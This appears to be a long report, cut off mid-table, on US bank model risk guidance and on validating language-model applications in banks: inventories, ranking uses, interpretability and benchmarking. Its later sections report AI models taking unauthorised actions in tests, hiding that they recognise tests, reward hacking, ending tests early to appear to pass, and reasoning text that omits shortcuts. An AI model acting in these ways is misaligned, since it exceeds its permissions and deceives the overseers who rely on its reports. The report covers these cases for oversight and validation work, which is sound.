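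The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this tension at a senator's request. In *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), GAO accepted that SR 11-7 was not binding but concluded that it was still a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. The Federal Reserve had not submitted this one. GAO reasoned that the guidance had a substantial impact on banks because it could lead them to change their internal operations. The guidance nevertheless remained in use until 2026.

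The agencies state in the new guidance that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they reserve the power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says more cautiously that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism.

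An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its car-loan score cannot criticise the bank just for departing from the guidance. The examiner could act if the bank used the score to discriminate illegally, or relied on it to lend so recklessly that the bank itself was in danger. Otherwise, the examiner would have to argue that leaving such an important model unvalidated is itself unsafe. That argument is easier to win after a loss than before one, which is the main weakness of the new approach. Still, the stronger 2011 guidance did not lead the OCC to intervene at JPMorgan in early 2012, so the practical difference may be modest.

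Bank capital rules, by contrast, are binding. They contained their own validation requirements and a use test, which requires a bank to run its business on the same internal estimates it uses to compute capital.

The promise about criticism is also part of a wider political argument. In October 2026, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. She warned that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

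### The spreadsheet exclusion

The 2026 definition of a model excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets". The agencies mentioned spreadsheets only as a place where such calculations often occur. JPMorgan's VaR model would still have needed validation, because it applied a statistical method to market data to estimate losses, which fits the definition whatever software it ran on. A stand-alone spreadsheet that adds up the bank's car loan balances uses no such method, so it falls outside the definition, even though a wrong total could do real damage.

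The car-loan score is a less obvious case, because once the developers have set the weights, using it involves only multiplication and addition. It is still in scope because the developers used statistical theory to set the weights, provided the bank also considers it "complex", a word the agencies did not define. If an experienced banker had chosen the weights by judgement, the bank could plausibly treat the score as a fixed set of rules and leave it out.

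A bank could also go wrong by classifying each spreadsheet in a model separately. The faulty formula in JPMorgan's VaR model was simple arithmetic on its own, so a bank might decide that the spreadsheet containing it needed no validation, even though the VaR depended on it. In 2011 the supervisors asked banks to validate every component of a model, including its inputs and processing. The new guidance still covers a model's "construction", which a careful validator would take to include the spreadsheets that feed it. But it no longer includes the warning about spreadsheets, and Orrick's advice that the new definition may remove "spreadsheet calculations" from a bank's inventory omits the word "simple". A bank that took this advice literally could drop from its inventory the kind of tool that failed in 2012.

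### Generative and agentic AI

Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI but keeps other AI models in scope. The agencies did not define these terms, but some cases are clear. A language model that summarises a phone call is excluded. A model that combines hundreds of decision trees to estimate the chance of default remains in scope, even though nobody can follow how it reaches its estimate by reading the formula, so the exclusion does not depend on how hard a model is to understand.

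The exclusion does not depend on the model's output either. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, had questioned whether text from a generative model counts as a "quantitative estimate" under the 2011 definition. That question no longer matters because of the footnote. JPMorgan's experimental portfolio agents produce quantitative output, but they are still out of scope because they are agents.

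For anything the guidance leaves out, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the choice of controls. Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that the general expectations for risk management still apply. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026), an opinion article critical of the exclusion, describes banks as relying on their existing model risk practices until the agencies provide more guidance. The footnote does not specify model risk practices, so a bank could put a language model under its technology or vendor controls without having a model validator review it.

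The boundary is harder to maintain when a bank connects two systems. Suppose a language model reads applicants' payslips and passes their monthly income to the car-loan score. Only the score is in scope, but the agencies list input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk. To validate the score properly, its validators therefore also need to test how often the language model misreads a payslip, which they could do by running it on several hundred payslips with known incomes.

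Although the new guidance excludes generative AI, it would be easier to apply to generative AI than the 2011 guidance it replaced. Under the 2011 guidance, validators were expected to review the theory, assumptions and calculations behind every model. When evaluating a model's theory is impractical, the agencies now accept interpretability measures, which help explain the model's outputs, or comparison with other models.

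Ten days after the change, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in her speech *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that supervisors had extended the old guidance beyond its original purpose. She also argued that new and fast-changing technologies may need a different approach, but she left open which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI. The OCC (2026) took up that question in November with a framework for its examiners.

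### Had the guidance become a rulebook?

Banks had complained about the 2011 guidance before the agencies replaced it. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade association, called for its repeal in April 2025. FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"* reports that the institute told the White House in October that outdated supervisory frameworks were delaying AI tools for fraud detection, cybersecurity and risk management. The American Bankers Association asked for an update rather than repeal. It wanted the agencies to consult the public first, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), but they did not.

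The Consumer Bankers Association made the most detailed case. It considered the guidance a sound foundation, even for AI, but said that many sections were prescriptive and that examiners applied them inconsistently. Banks unsure whether a low-risk AI tool counted as a model might delay or abandon it. The association objected to independent review of the lowest-risk models and said that banks struggled to get even part of the required information from large AI vendors. It also complained that non-bank lenders did not face the same scrutiny, and proposed extending the guidance to them. This suggests that it saw some value in the rules, or at least wanted its competitors to bear the same burden.

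Trade associations have an interest in lighter supervision, so supervisors' statements are better evidence that supervision had become stricter than the written guidance. The 2011 guidance asked for an annual *review*, which could confirm earlier validation work. Yet in 2025 the OCC had to clarify that it did not require community banks to *validate* their models every year. Bowman's remark about supervisors stretching the guidance is further evidence. Neither statement shows how much AI adoption the guidance prevented, and by 2025 the largest banks had given language models to hundreds of thousands of employees.

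*BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* reports that senior model risk executives at US banks, who had to carry out the guidance, opposed its repeal, and that practitioners wanted consistent supervision and audit of models. Central Banking, which carried the same article, adds that the Bank Policy Institute had not necessarily persuaded risk managers at its own member banks. These executives have an interest too, since the guidance gave their departments much of their authority. But JPMorgan's reviewers lacked that authority in 2012, and a validator who wants to delay a profitable model is in a stronger position when a supervisor expects the delay.

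Another argument for the change is that validation standards tend to leave out the risk of not using a model. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the old guidance addressed the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance recognises both risks. A bank that spends six months approving a better fraud detector suffers six months of avoidable fraud. That is a good reason to review low-risk tools quickly, which the materiality test allows, but a weaker reason to exclude generative AI from the guidance altogether, because many fraud detectors are not generative and remain in scope.

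Banks learned from the exclusion that the guidance did not apply to generative AI, but not what to do instead. *Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’* reports that banks welcomed the chance to prioritise their model reviews but worried about AI and further policy changes. One model risk executive said "nobody knows what to do".

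## Listing and ranking AI uses in a model inventory

A bank can't validate a model it has forgotten about, so the 2011 guidance (reproduced in FDIC, 2024) called for an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. Each business line could keep its own list, but one party had to keep a list for the whole bank so that the bank could judge its total model risk.

The inventory entry for the VaR model that JPMorgan adopted in January 2012 would have listed its owner (the Chief Investment Office), its purpose (daily trading limits and quarterly reports), its inputs (market prices and trading data) and its output (a daily loss figure). The guidance also suggested recording restrictions, the people responsible, validation dates, exceptions to policy and how long the model should remain valid. The last two would have been the useful fields in 2012, because an expiry date would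 have given someone a reason to check whether the office had automated its spreadsheets.

One inventory entry was enough because the model did one job. The bank used the model's figure for both limits and reports, but any error in it would be the same in both, so one validation could cover them. To apply the model to something else, such as mortgages, someone would have had to find new data and rewrite the formulas. Whoever kept the inventory had a fair chance of hearing about a project like that.

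### Why one entry is not enough for a general-purpose model

An employee can put a general-purpose model to a new use without starting a project. Someone who has been using it to shorten emails can paste in a company's accounts and ask whether the bank should lend to it. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2025) call this usage risk, meaning that people can use an off-the-shelf model for more than the bank approved. The trade publication Risk.net reports on its *Risk Management* page that banks have to manage hundreds if not thousands of new applications of language models. If an inventory covered them all in a single entry, the stated purpose would be too vague for a validator to tell which errors matter.

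Some AI uses never reach the inventory. *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026) reports that an employee at the bank owned by CB Financial Services uploaded customer data to an unauthorised AI app. The bank says it contacted the vendor before a model could train on the data. An inventory would not have stopped this employee, because it can only record the tools a bank knows about. A bank that wants to keep staff off other tools has to block them.

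The list can also go out of date even when everyone at the bank follows the rules. For example, a vendor may add a "summarise" button to customer-records software that the bank licensed years ago. The bank reviewed the software at the time and isn't due to review it again until the contract comes up for renewal. By then, staff may have relied on the summaries for two years.

WatersTechnology's *Model risk in the age of generative AI* describes executives having to decide whether applications built on language models count as models. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026), the Risk.net version of the same article, reports that only two of the 13 banks Risk.net canvassed, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, put language models through model validation by default. The others, including Citi and JPMorgan, decide according to the level of risk.

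Another Risk.net article, *Banks split over AI risk management*, finds that banks also differ in who handles AI, with some giving it to their model risk specialists and others treating it as a risk for senior leadership to oversee. Either approach can work, but under the second, AI uses are more likely to end up on a separate list kept by different people. If the car-loan score and the language model that reads payslips for it are on different lists, the person validating the score may not learn where its income figures come from.

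### Three uses of one model

Suppose a bank buys access to one model and uses it to summarise meeting notes, draft credit memos and file payment instructions. A credit memo is the document that sets out the case for a loan to the people who approve it. The three entries might look like this:

| | Meeting notes | Credit memos | Payment instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Office technology | Corporate lending | Payment operations |
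| Purpose | Summarise internal meetings | Draft the case for loans of up to $10 million | Turn approved invoices into payments |
| Inputs | Transcripts | Company accounts, outside research | Invoices, supplier list |
| Output | One-page summary | Draft memo | Instruction in the payment system |
| Limits | No customer meetings | An analyst checks every figure | Known suppliers only; $50,000 per payment |
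| Next validation | When the use changes | In 12 months | In 3 months |
| Consequence of an error | Confusion about what people agreed | A bad loan | Money sent to the wrong place |
| Reversibility | Easy | Easy until the bank signs the loan | Hard once the money has gone |
| Autonomy | Attendees read the summary | An analyst edits, a committee decides | Nobody sees the payment first |
| Rank | 3 | 2 | 1 |

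Meeting notes clearly come last. The order of the other two is less obvious, because a bad $10 million loan is far worse than a wrong $50,000 payment. Suppose, for illustration, that the model makes a serious error in one item out of 200, whatever the task.

- **Payments:** The bank files 4,000 a month, averaging $15,000. Twenty go wrong, which sends $300,000 astray. If the bank recovers 80% of it, the loss is $60,000 a month.
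- **Credit memos:** The bank drafts 100 a month, so one has a serious error every two months. If analysts catch nine out of ten of these errors and each one they miss costs $400,000 on average, the loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × $400,000 = $20,000 a month.

Payments therefore rank first, but only because the analysts are careful. If they grow used to good drafts and catch only half the errors, the loss on credit memos rises to $100,000 a month and the order reverses. This could easily happen, since the errors can be hard to spot. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that a model may describe a trend correctly while badly misstating the financial figures. The ranking assumes that an analyst checks every figure, and the bank should test that assumption like any other.

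A bank could instead score each criterion from 1 to 3 and add up the scores. This is quick, but a chatbot that refunds $20 fees without supervision could get the same total as a tool that drafts memos for $50 million loans. It seems better to rank each use by the consequences of an error, then move it up if errors are hard to undo or nobody checks the output. The ranking would also take into account how often the same error could repeat before someone notices.

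None of the three uses clearly produces a "quantitative estimate". The payment instruction contains a number, but the model copied it from an invoice. A bank that listed only the uses that met SR 11-7's definition of a model could leave out all three, including the one that moves money.

### Ranking by technical complexity

All three uses run on the same model, which has billions of parameters and no readable formula. A bank that ranked them by technical complexity would put all three in the top tier. It would then have to validate meeting summaries as thoroughly as payments or, more likely, validate everything less thoroughly. Risk.net's 2026 *Model Risk* study of 44 banks found that model risk teams were taking on more AI work without more resources, so validating meeting summaries would leave less time for validating payments.

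Complexity was a more useful guide when it varied from model to model. A model with many assumptions has more places where an error could go unnoticed, and the Federal Reserve still counts complexity towards a model's inherent risk, alongside the quality of its inputs. But the 2026 guidance bases materiality on purpose and exposure, which differ between the three uses even though the model is the same. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC takes a similar view of AI in its framework for examiners.

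Other proposals keep complexity as one factor among several. Bhattacharyya and colleagues would rate a use by how much the business relies on it, the impact of errors, the complexity of the modelling choices and whether the bank can put the necessary controls in place. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* explains that the guidelines Singapore's financial regulator proposed in 2025 combine impact, complexity and reliance. This can work if the bank measures the complexity of what it built around the model. A tool that searches several databases before drafting a memo can fail in more ways than one that shortens a transcript. The payment tool still ranks first, although it may be the simplest of the three to build.

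### The AI application as the unit of validation

Each column of the table describes an AI application, which is a model version together with the prompts, data sources, tools and limits the bank gives it for one use. Validating the whole application makes sense because changing any of these parts can change the risk. If the bank raises the payment limit from $50,000 to $500,000, the model behaves as before, but its worst single mistake costs ten times as much.

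The idea departs less from past practice than it might seem. Under the 2011 guidance, a car-loan score adapted for motorcycle loans could already need its own inventory entry, and the supervisors suggested listing a model's components, including other models. In the process that Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe, the bank identifies a use and assesses its risk before developers choose a model for it. Iason, a consultancy, recommends extending inventories to whole generative AI workflows and thinks banks can do so without an entirely new governance system.

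General chat tools fit an inventory less well because they have no single purpose, and a bank with 100,000 users can't write an entry for every question those users ask. The bank could list the chat tool once, with a statement of what staff may not use it for, and add an entry whenever a team starts to depend on it for a regular task. A saved prompt that a lending team runs on every application would then need its own entry, unlike a one-off question about a spreadsheet formula. Any cutoff for regular use would be somewhat arbitrary, and the bank would still depend on the team to report the prompt.

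### Faults in the shared model

Applications listed separately in the inventory can fail together if they use the same model. Accountants often write a loss in brackets, so "(2.1)" can mean a loss of $2.1 million. Suppose the vendor releases a new version of the model that sometimes ignores the brackets. Credit memos then report some losses as profits, and meeting summaries do the same. The payment tool reads a supplier's credit note, which reduces what the bank owes, as another invoice and pays it. Each application's owner corrects a few odd cases, but nobody notices that the errors in all three have the same cause.

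Suppose a bank has 300 applications built on the same model, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, the bank should expect three a month, and a month with ten or more would come about once in 80 years. If every failure comes from the shared model, the average is still three a month, but all 300 applications fail at once about every eight years. The real pattern lies between these two cases, since a fault in reading brackets won't affect a tool that never sees accounts. But the bank can't distinguish the two cases using 300 separate validation reports that each put the risk at 1%.

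The 2026 guidance still covers this aggregate risk, including reliance on common assumptions, data or methods. Applications built on one language model share all of these. But the guidance excludes generative AI, so a bank that follows it literally could assess its aggregate risk without counting what may be its largest shared dependency. The bank would consider the language model only where it feeds a model that is in scope, such as the car-loan score.

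A bank can fix most of this by giving the shared model its own entry, listing the vendor, version, known weaknesses and links to every application that uses it. The entry should rank at least as high as the riskiest application, and perhaps higher, since 200 low-ranked uses can add up to a serious disruption. When someone finds the bracket error in a credit memo, the bank can use the links to see who else needs to know.

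This only works if the bank knows which model each product contains. The Australian financial regulator APRA (2026) found that vendors increasingly embed AI in software, platforms and developer tools, where buyers may not be able to see the underlying model. Two products from different companies can run on the same model without the bank knowing. APRA therefore expects firms to map the full supply chain, including their vendors' own suppliers.

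### How complete the inventories are

APRA's evidence comes closest to an outside check. In late 2025, APRA examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees, though its letter does not say how many. It was concerned that staff were using AI tools outside approved controls, and found that many firms relied on written policy or on detecting such use afterwards instead of blocking it. It now expects every firm to keep an inventory of both AI tools and AI uses. Recording uses is helpful because even a complete list of tools may not show that one of them drafts the firm's credit memos.

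Surveys are weaker evidence on this point, since a firm can report only the uses it knows about. The Swiss supervisor FINMA (2025) surveyed about 400 institutions, including banks, insurers and fund managers, between November 2024 and January 2025 and found that around half used AI or were developing applications. A summary of the results by datenrecht.ch gives an average of five applications in use and nine in development. Five is plausible for a small firm that counts ChatGPT as one application, but would be surprisingly low if the firm counted each task its staff use ChatGPT for.

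Risk.net's study of 44 banks has the same difficulty. Its smallest inventories hold 25 to 74 models and one very large US bank's holds between 2,500 and 4,999, but a long inventory can have more gaps than a short one. The study's findings on logs, the records of what users ask and what the model answers, are more informative. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* reports that roughly half of the banks keep logs but use them mainly for audits or to investigate incidents. Only one, a specialist European lender, records and reviews every prompt and output. A bank without logs is unlikely to notice that a team has started using the meeting summariser on loan applications.

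In Britain, the best evidence concerns AI systems that firms buy. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Outside suppliers are involved in 53% of firms' most important AI systems, according to Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. About 100 firms completed the whole survey, and only 24% said they understood these third-party systems in depth, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Financial Times' coverage. The rest may well have listed the systems, but they would struggle to fill in the fields for components and limitations. The same report says that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, so few firms should yet have many entries like the payment tool.

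Internal auditors could measure completeness more directly by comparing the inventory with an independently compiled list, such as one based on network traffic. If the traffic shows staff using 60 AI tools and the inventory contains 40 of them, the inventory is probably about two-thirds complete. This estimate assumes that tools visible in the traffic are no more likely to be in the inventory than other AI tools. But AI inside software the bank already owns is less likely to be listed, and its traffic looks like ordinary use of that software. The true figure is therefore probably lower.

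## Checking a model's design when its behaviour was learned

Once an application is in the inventory, validators can examine its conceptual soundness, which means whether its design, assumptions, data and construction suit its purpose. For a conventional model, they do this by reading the theory, testing the assumptions and rebuilding the calculation.

### Reading, testing and rebuilding a VaR model

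Suppose a validator receives a model that computes VaR as 1.645 × volatility × exposure, with a document explaining each part. The validator first checks whether the method suits the portfolio. This formula assumes that the portfolio's value moves in proportion to market prices, which is roughly true of shares but not of many options. A bank with many options needs another method, however well the developer has coded this one.

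The validator then tests the assumptions against data. Under the bell curve, a daily return more than four standard deviations below the average should occur about once in 126 years of trading. If the bank finds three such days in the past ten years, the bell curve badly underestimates how often extreme losses occur. It may still be good enough for a 95% VaR, which depends on more ordinary days, but the bank should not use the model to estimate rare losses.

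The validator rebuilds the calculation by writing a new program based on the developer's document, without looking at the developer's code, and runs both programs on the same inputs. If the results agree on each of 250 days, the code probably does what the document describes. If the rebuilt figure is always twice as high, one program is wrong, and comparing them row by row will show where. Agreement is little evidence that the theory is right, because both programs would share any bad assumption in the document.

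A rebuild would very likely have exposed the London Whale error. But it was an error only because the spreadsheet divided by a sum where Hagan had specified an average. Dividing a difference by a sum can be reasonable, as when geographers detect vegetation in satellite images. Without Hagan's specification, a validator could have objected that the VaR was too low, but could not have called the formula a coding mistake.

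### What a frontier developer specifies

The developer of a frontier model makes design decisions too, choosing the training text, the structure of the network and what to reward in training. The arithmetic is also fully specified, so anyone with the parameters and the code could recompute an output, apart from small rounding differences and the random choice of words.

However, this rebuild would only confirm that the vendor's computers do the model's arithmetic correctly. If the model misreads "(2.1)" in a set of accounts, a loss of $2.1 million, as a profit, the rebuilt model will do the same. No document from the developer specifies what the model should compute for that input, so the validator has nothing to compare the result with. Anthropic writes of large language models on its interpretability research home page that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

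For some tasks, the bank can find a specification elsewhere. Accountants agree on what the brackets mean, so the bank can call a misreading wrong whatever the developer intended. The same goes for a date, a total or an account number. A summary of a phone call is harder to judge, because two experienced bankers may disagree about whether it should include a passing complaint about a fee. Before testing an application, the bank should write down what it will count as an error.

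Checking the training data is harder still. Validators of the car-loan score can look for gaps in 60,000 loans. General-purpose models train on petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to test the integrity of that much data. They recommend that validators review published research on the model's abilities and weaknesses. This is sensible, but the vendor may have replaced a version by the time researchers have tested it and published their results.

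### Stated aims and test results

Developers publish what they want their models to do. Despite its name, OpenAI's Model Spec describes intended behaviour in general terms and does not give the right output for each input. Anthropic's *Alignment*, a web page about one of the company's research teams, describes work on training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest. The team also says it will "attempt to implement" an ideal persona for its models. "Attempt" is accurate because a developer cannot write honesty into a model the way a programmer writes a payment limit into software. The developer can only reward honest answers in training and then test how widely that behaviour carries over to other situations.

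A validator can still test a model against an aim like honesty. For example, they could give the credit-memo tool 200 sets of accounts with the interest expense removed, and count the memos that contain an invented figure. If six do, the bank has measured a failure rate of 3% on that task. But the aim of honesty doesn't determine whether the tool should have left a blank, given a labelled estimate or refused to write the memo. The validator also can't trace the six failures to a line that someone could correct, as they could with the spreadsheet.

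Recent incidents show both the value and the limits of developers' test results. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities, risks and test results.

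The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a bank's own tools might not behave this way. But a validator who had read about the second fault would know to test whether a payment agent gets around the supplier check when an invoice is overdue. The validator could not work out from the system card how often this would happen at the bank or what would trigger it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers, among other things, whether the model could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, how well its safeguards resist manipulation, and whether people could lose control of it. Its section on cheating and overreach is directly relevant to a bank that wants an agent to file payments. The rest mostly concerns dangers to the public, and a low risk of helping with chemical weapons, for example, is not evidence that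 a model reads accounts correctly.

Developers don't always publish such documents in time for a validator to use them. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Google published its safety report on that model weeks after releasing it, and that an AI governance expert called the report "meager". A bank that adopted the model on its first day would have had to validate it without the developer's results.

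### Interpretability measures

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept interpretability measures and benchmarking as substitutes for a review of a model's theory. These are the obvious methods to try on a language model, even though the 2026 guidance doesn't cover language models.

Interpretability measures work fairly well on a model that combines hundreds of decision trees to estimate the chance of default. SHAP, a common method, divides a prediction among its inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the prediction, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. Suppose the model gives the average applicant a 4% chance of default and one applicant 9%. SHAP might attribute the difference of 5 percentage points to missed payments (+4), low income (+2) and a long-held job (−1). If missed payments lowered the estimate, the validator would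 know something was wrong without reading the trees.

With ten inputs, SHAP has 1,024 combinations to evaluate. If each word of a 5,000-word annual report is an input, the number of combinations has more than 1,500 digits, so SHAP has to approximate. The output is also text rather than a single number, and a 300-word memo on that report gives 1.5 million pairs of input and output words. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list the computation required and the restriction to individual words among the weaknesses of SHAP and a similar method, LIME. A validator wants to know whether the memo reflects a broken loan condition on page 40, which is hard to judge from scores for single words.

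Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest tracing each fact in the output to its source. If a memo reports a profit of $2.1 million and the source shows "(2.1)", which means a loss, an analyst can spot the mistake in seconds. But this explains only one memo. They call explaining how the model behaves in general a "significantly harder problem", and think it may require a new definition of explainability for generative models. A bank that approves a tool for a year needs this general explanation because it will use the tool on accounts that no validator has seen.

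Some researchers have looked for that account in the parameters themselves. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the hope of reading a neural network like a computer program. One obstacle is that a single neuron (one of the network's small computing units) usually plays a part in several unrelated concepts. Another is that a strong connection between two components can be misleading, because they may never be active at the same time. To study such connections, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer network. Frontier models are vastly larger, so even complete success on this network would leave most of the work undone.

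Two leading research teams have moved away from this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in December 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. He writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to reach, but that the company increasingly needs interpretability to investigate misbehaviour in current models. Bank validators are therefore unlikely to get a full explanation of a frontier model soon, but they can expect better tools for answering specific questions.

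*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which translates a model's internal activity into text. It uses two copies of a language model. One turns the list of numbers representing that activity into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model had internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not include this.

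That finding matters to anyone who validates by testing, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. But the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a description could allow a good reconstruction and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by other methods, and a validator would have to do the same. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

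Other tools detect a particular behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is taking a shortcut to earn a good score without doing the task properly. Goodfire is an interpretability company with an interest in the result, but the finding is plausible because the detector only has to recognise one kind of behaviour. The detector would not catch a model that honestly misread a set of accounts.

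Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Much like a model validator, they compared what a change was supposed to do with what it did inside the model. They could do this because anyone can download the parameters of the models they studied. A bank that uses a model through a vendor's service would have to ask the vendor to run such tests.

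### Benchmarking

A bank can compare models without seeing inside them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues are most interested in comparisons with simpler methods. For example, a bank could compare a language model's summaries with those of a program that only copies a document's most important sentences. If employees find the copied sentences just as useful, the bank has little reason to accept the extra risk of a language model.

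Comparing two language models is less informative, because they may have learned from much the same text. Suppose two models each misread the profit in 5 of 500 sets of accounts. If their errors were independent, they would both misread the same set in only about one in 20 such tests. If they share four of their five errors, they have a common weakness, and a bank that uses one to check the other will miss most of the mistakes. The bank would learn more by comparing the model with an ordinary program that finds the profit line and applies the rule about brackets. The program will fail on unusual layouts, but the validator can read its code and see why.

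Benchmarking also differs from assessing conceptual soundness, because it can show that one model is better than another without showing whether either is suitable. Being better than the alternative may be enough for a low-ranked use such as meeting notes, but not for payments, where both models could be unacceptable.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like the documentation a validator wants, but it may not explain the answer. For example, the reasoning behind a credit memo might mention falling sales, high debt and a loss in brackets, and then recommend against the loan, even if other factors led to the recommendation.

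Anthropic tested this idea in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to questions. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning acknowledged using the hint only about one time in four. The figure may not apply to newer Claude models, but the experiment is still worrying for banks because their prompts contain many accidental hints. A relationship manager's note that the client "expects a quick approval" could influence a credit memo whose reasoning mentions only cash flow.

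Even when a model's written reasoning doesn't fully explain its behaviour, it can provide very useful leads for catching misbehaviour. Naru News also describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that sometimes ended software tests early to appear to have passed. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that could also read the reasoning caught 95%.

The usefulness of a model's written reasoning depends on how the developer trained the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), references to shortcuts in the reasoning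 fell by 61%, but solution features that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the total rose by the same 26%, to 126, the number missing from its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46. A reviewer who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking while it grew. This was a small run that did not feed into any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, references to shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise the content of its models' reasoning. A bank should ask each vendor whether it follows the same policy, and should follow it too if it trains a model further on its own data.

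Even without such accidents, written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra also uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step sequence, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).

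A bank can measure the problem on its own applications by repeating Anthropic's experiment. It could take 200 old loan files, add the relationship manager's note to each and count how many recommendations change. Suppose 30 change, but only 5 change when the validator reruns the original files. The note then probably caused about 25 of the changes. If the tool's reasoning mentions the note in only 8 of the 30 cases, the bank should not present that reasoning to its credit committee as the basis for the recommendation. It should probably also remove such notes from the tool's input.

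### Models that banks already accept without a full explanation

One could reasonably object that requiring a complete explanation of a language model would hold it to a higher standard than the machine-learning models banks already use. For years, banks have used models that they cannot fully explain, such as those built from hundreds of decision trees. Validators check the data, the definition of default, the choice of variables and how the model responds to small changes in its inputs, and the agencies accept this kind of indirect evidence.

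The objection is strongest when the language model's output is as limited as that of the decision trees. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish newly written text from bounded outputs, such as a category or a passage copied from a document. If a bank uses a language model to sort complaints into 12 categories, its category definitions serve as a specification. Validators can then test the tool much as they would any other classifier.

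Even when a language model only sorts complaints into categories, it receives the whole complaint, including the customer's name and spelling mistakes, while the decision trees receive only the fields that the bank chose. Validators therefore need to change those details and check that the category stays the same. The comparison with decision trees is much weaker when the language model writes free text, because a default model predicts one event, whereas a two-page credit memo may contain 50 claims and omit the most important one.

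### The part that the bank writes

The bank can use the language model for only some of the steps. Tavasoli, Sharbaf and Madani (2025), in *Responsible Innovation*, recommend that financial firms first ask whether they need a language model at all, and describe a hybrid design for cases where they do. In their example, the model looks for possible compliance risks in client messages, and fixed rules then determine the final classification or whether to escalate.

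The same approach works for the payment tool in the inventory. Suppose the model only reads each invoice and returns the supplier, invoice number and amount, and the bank's developers write ordinary code for everything else.

| Part | What the bank specifies | How a validator checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The wording of the request to the model | Compare the live wording with the approved version and test its effect |
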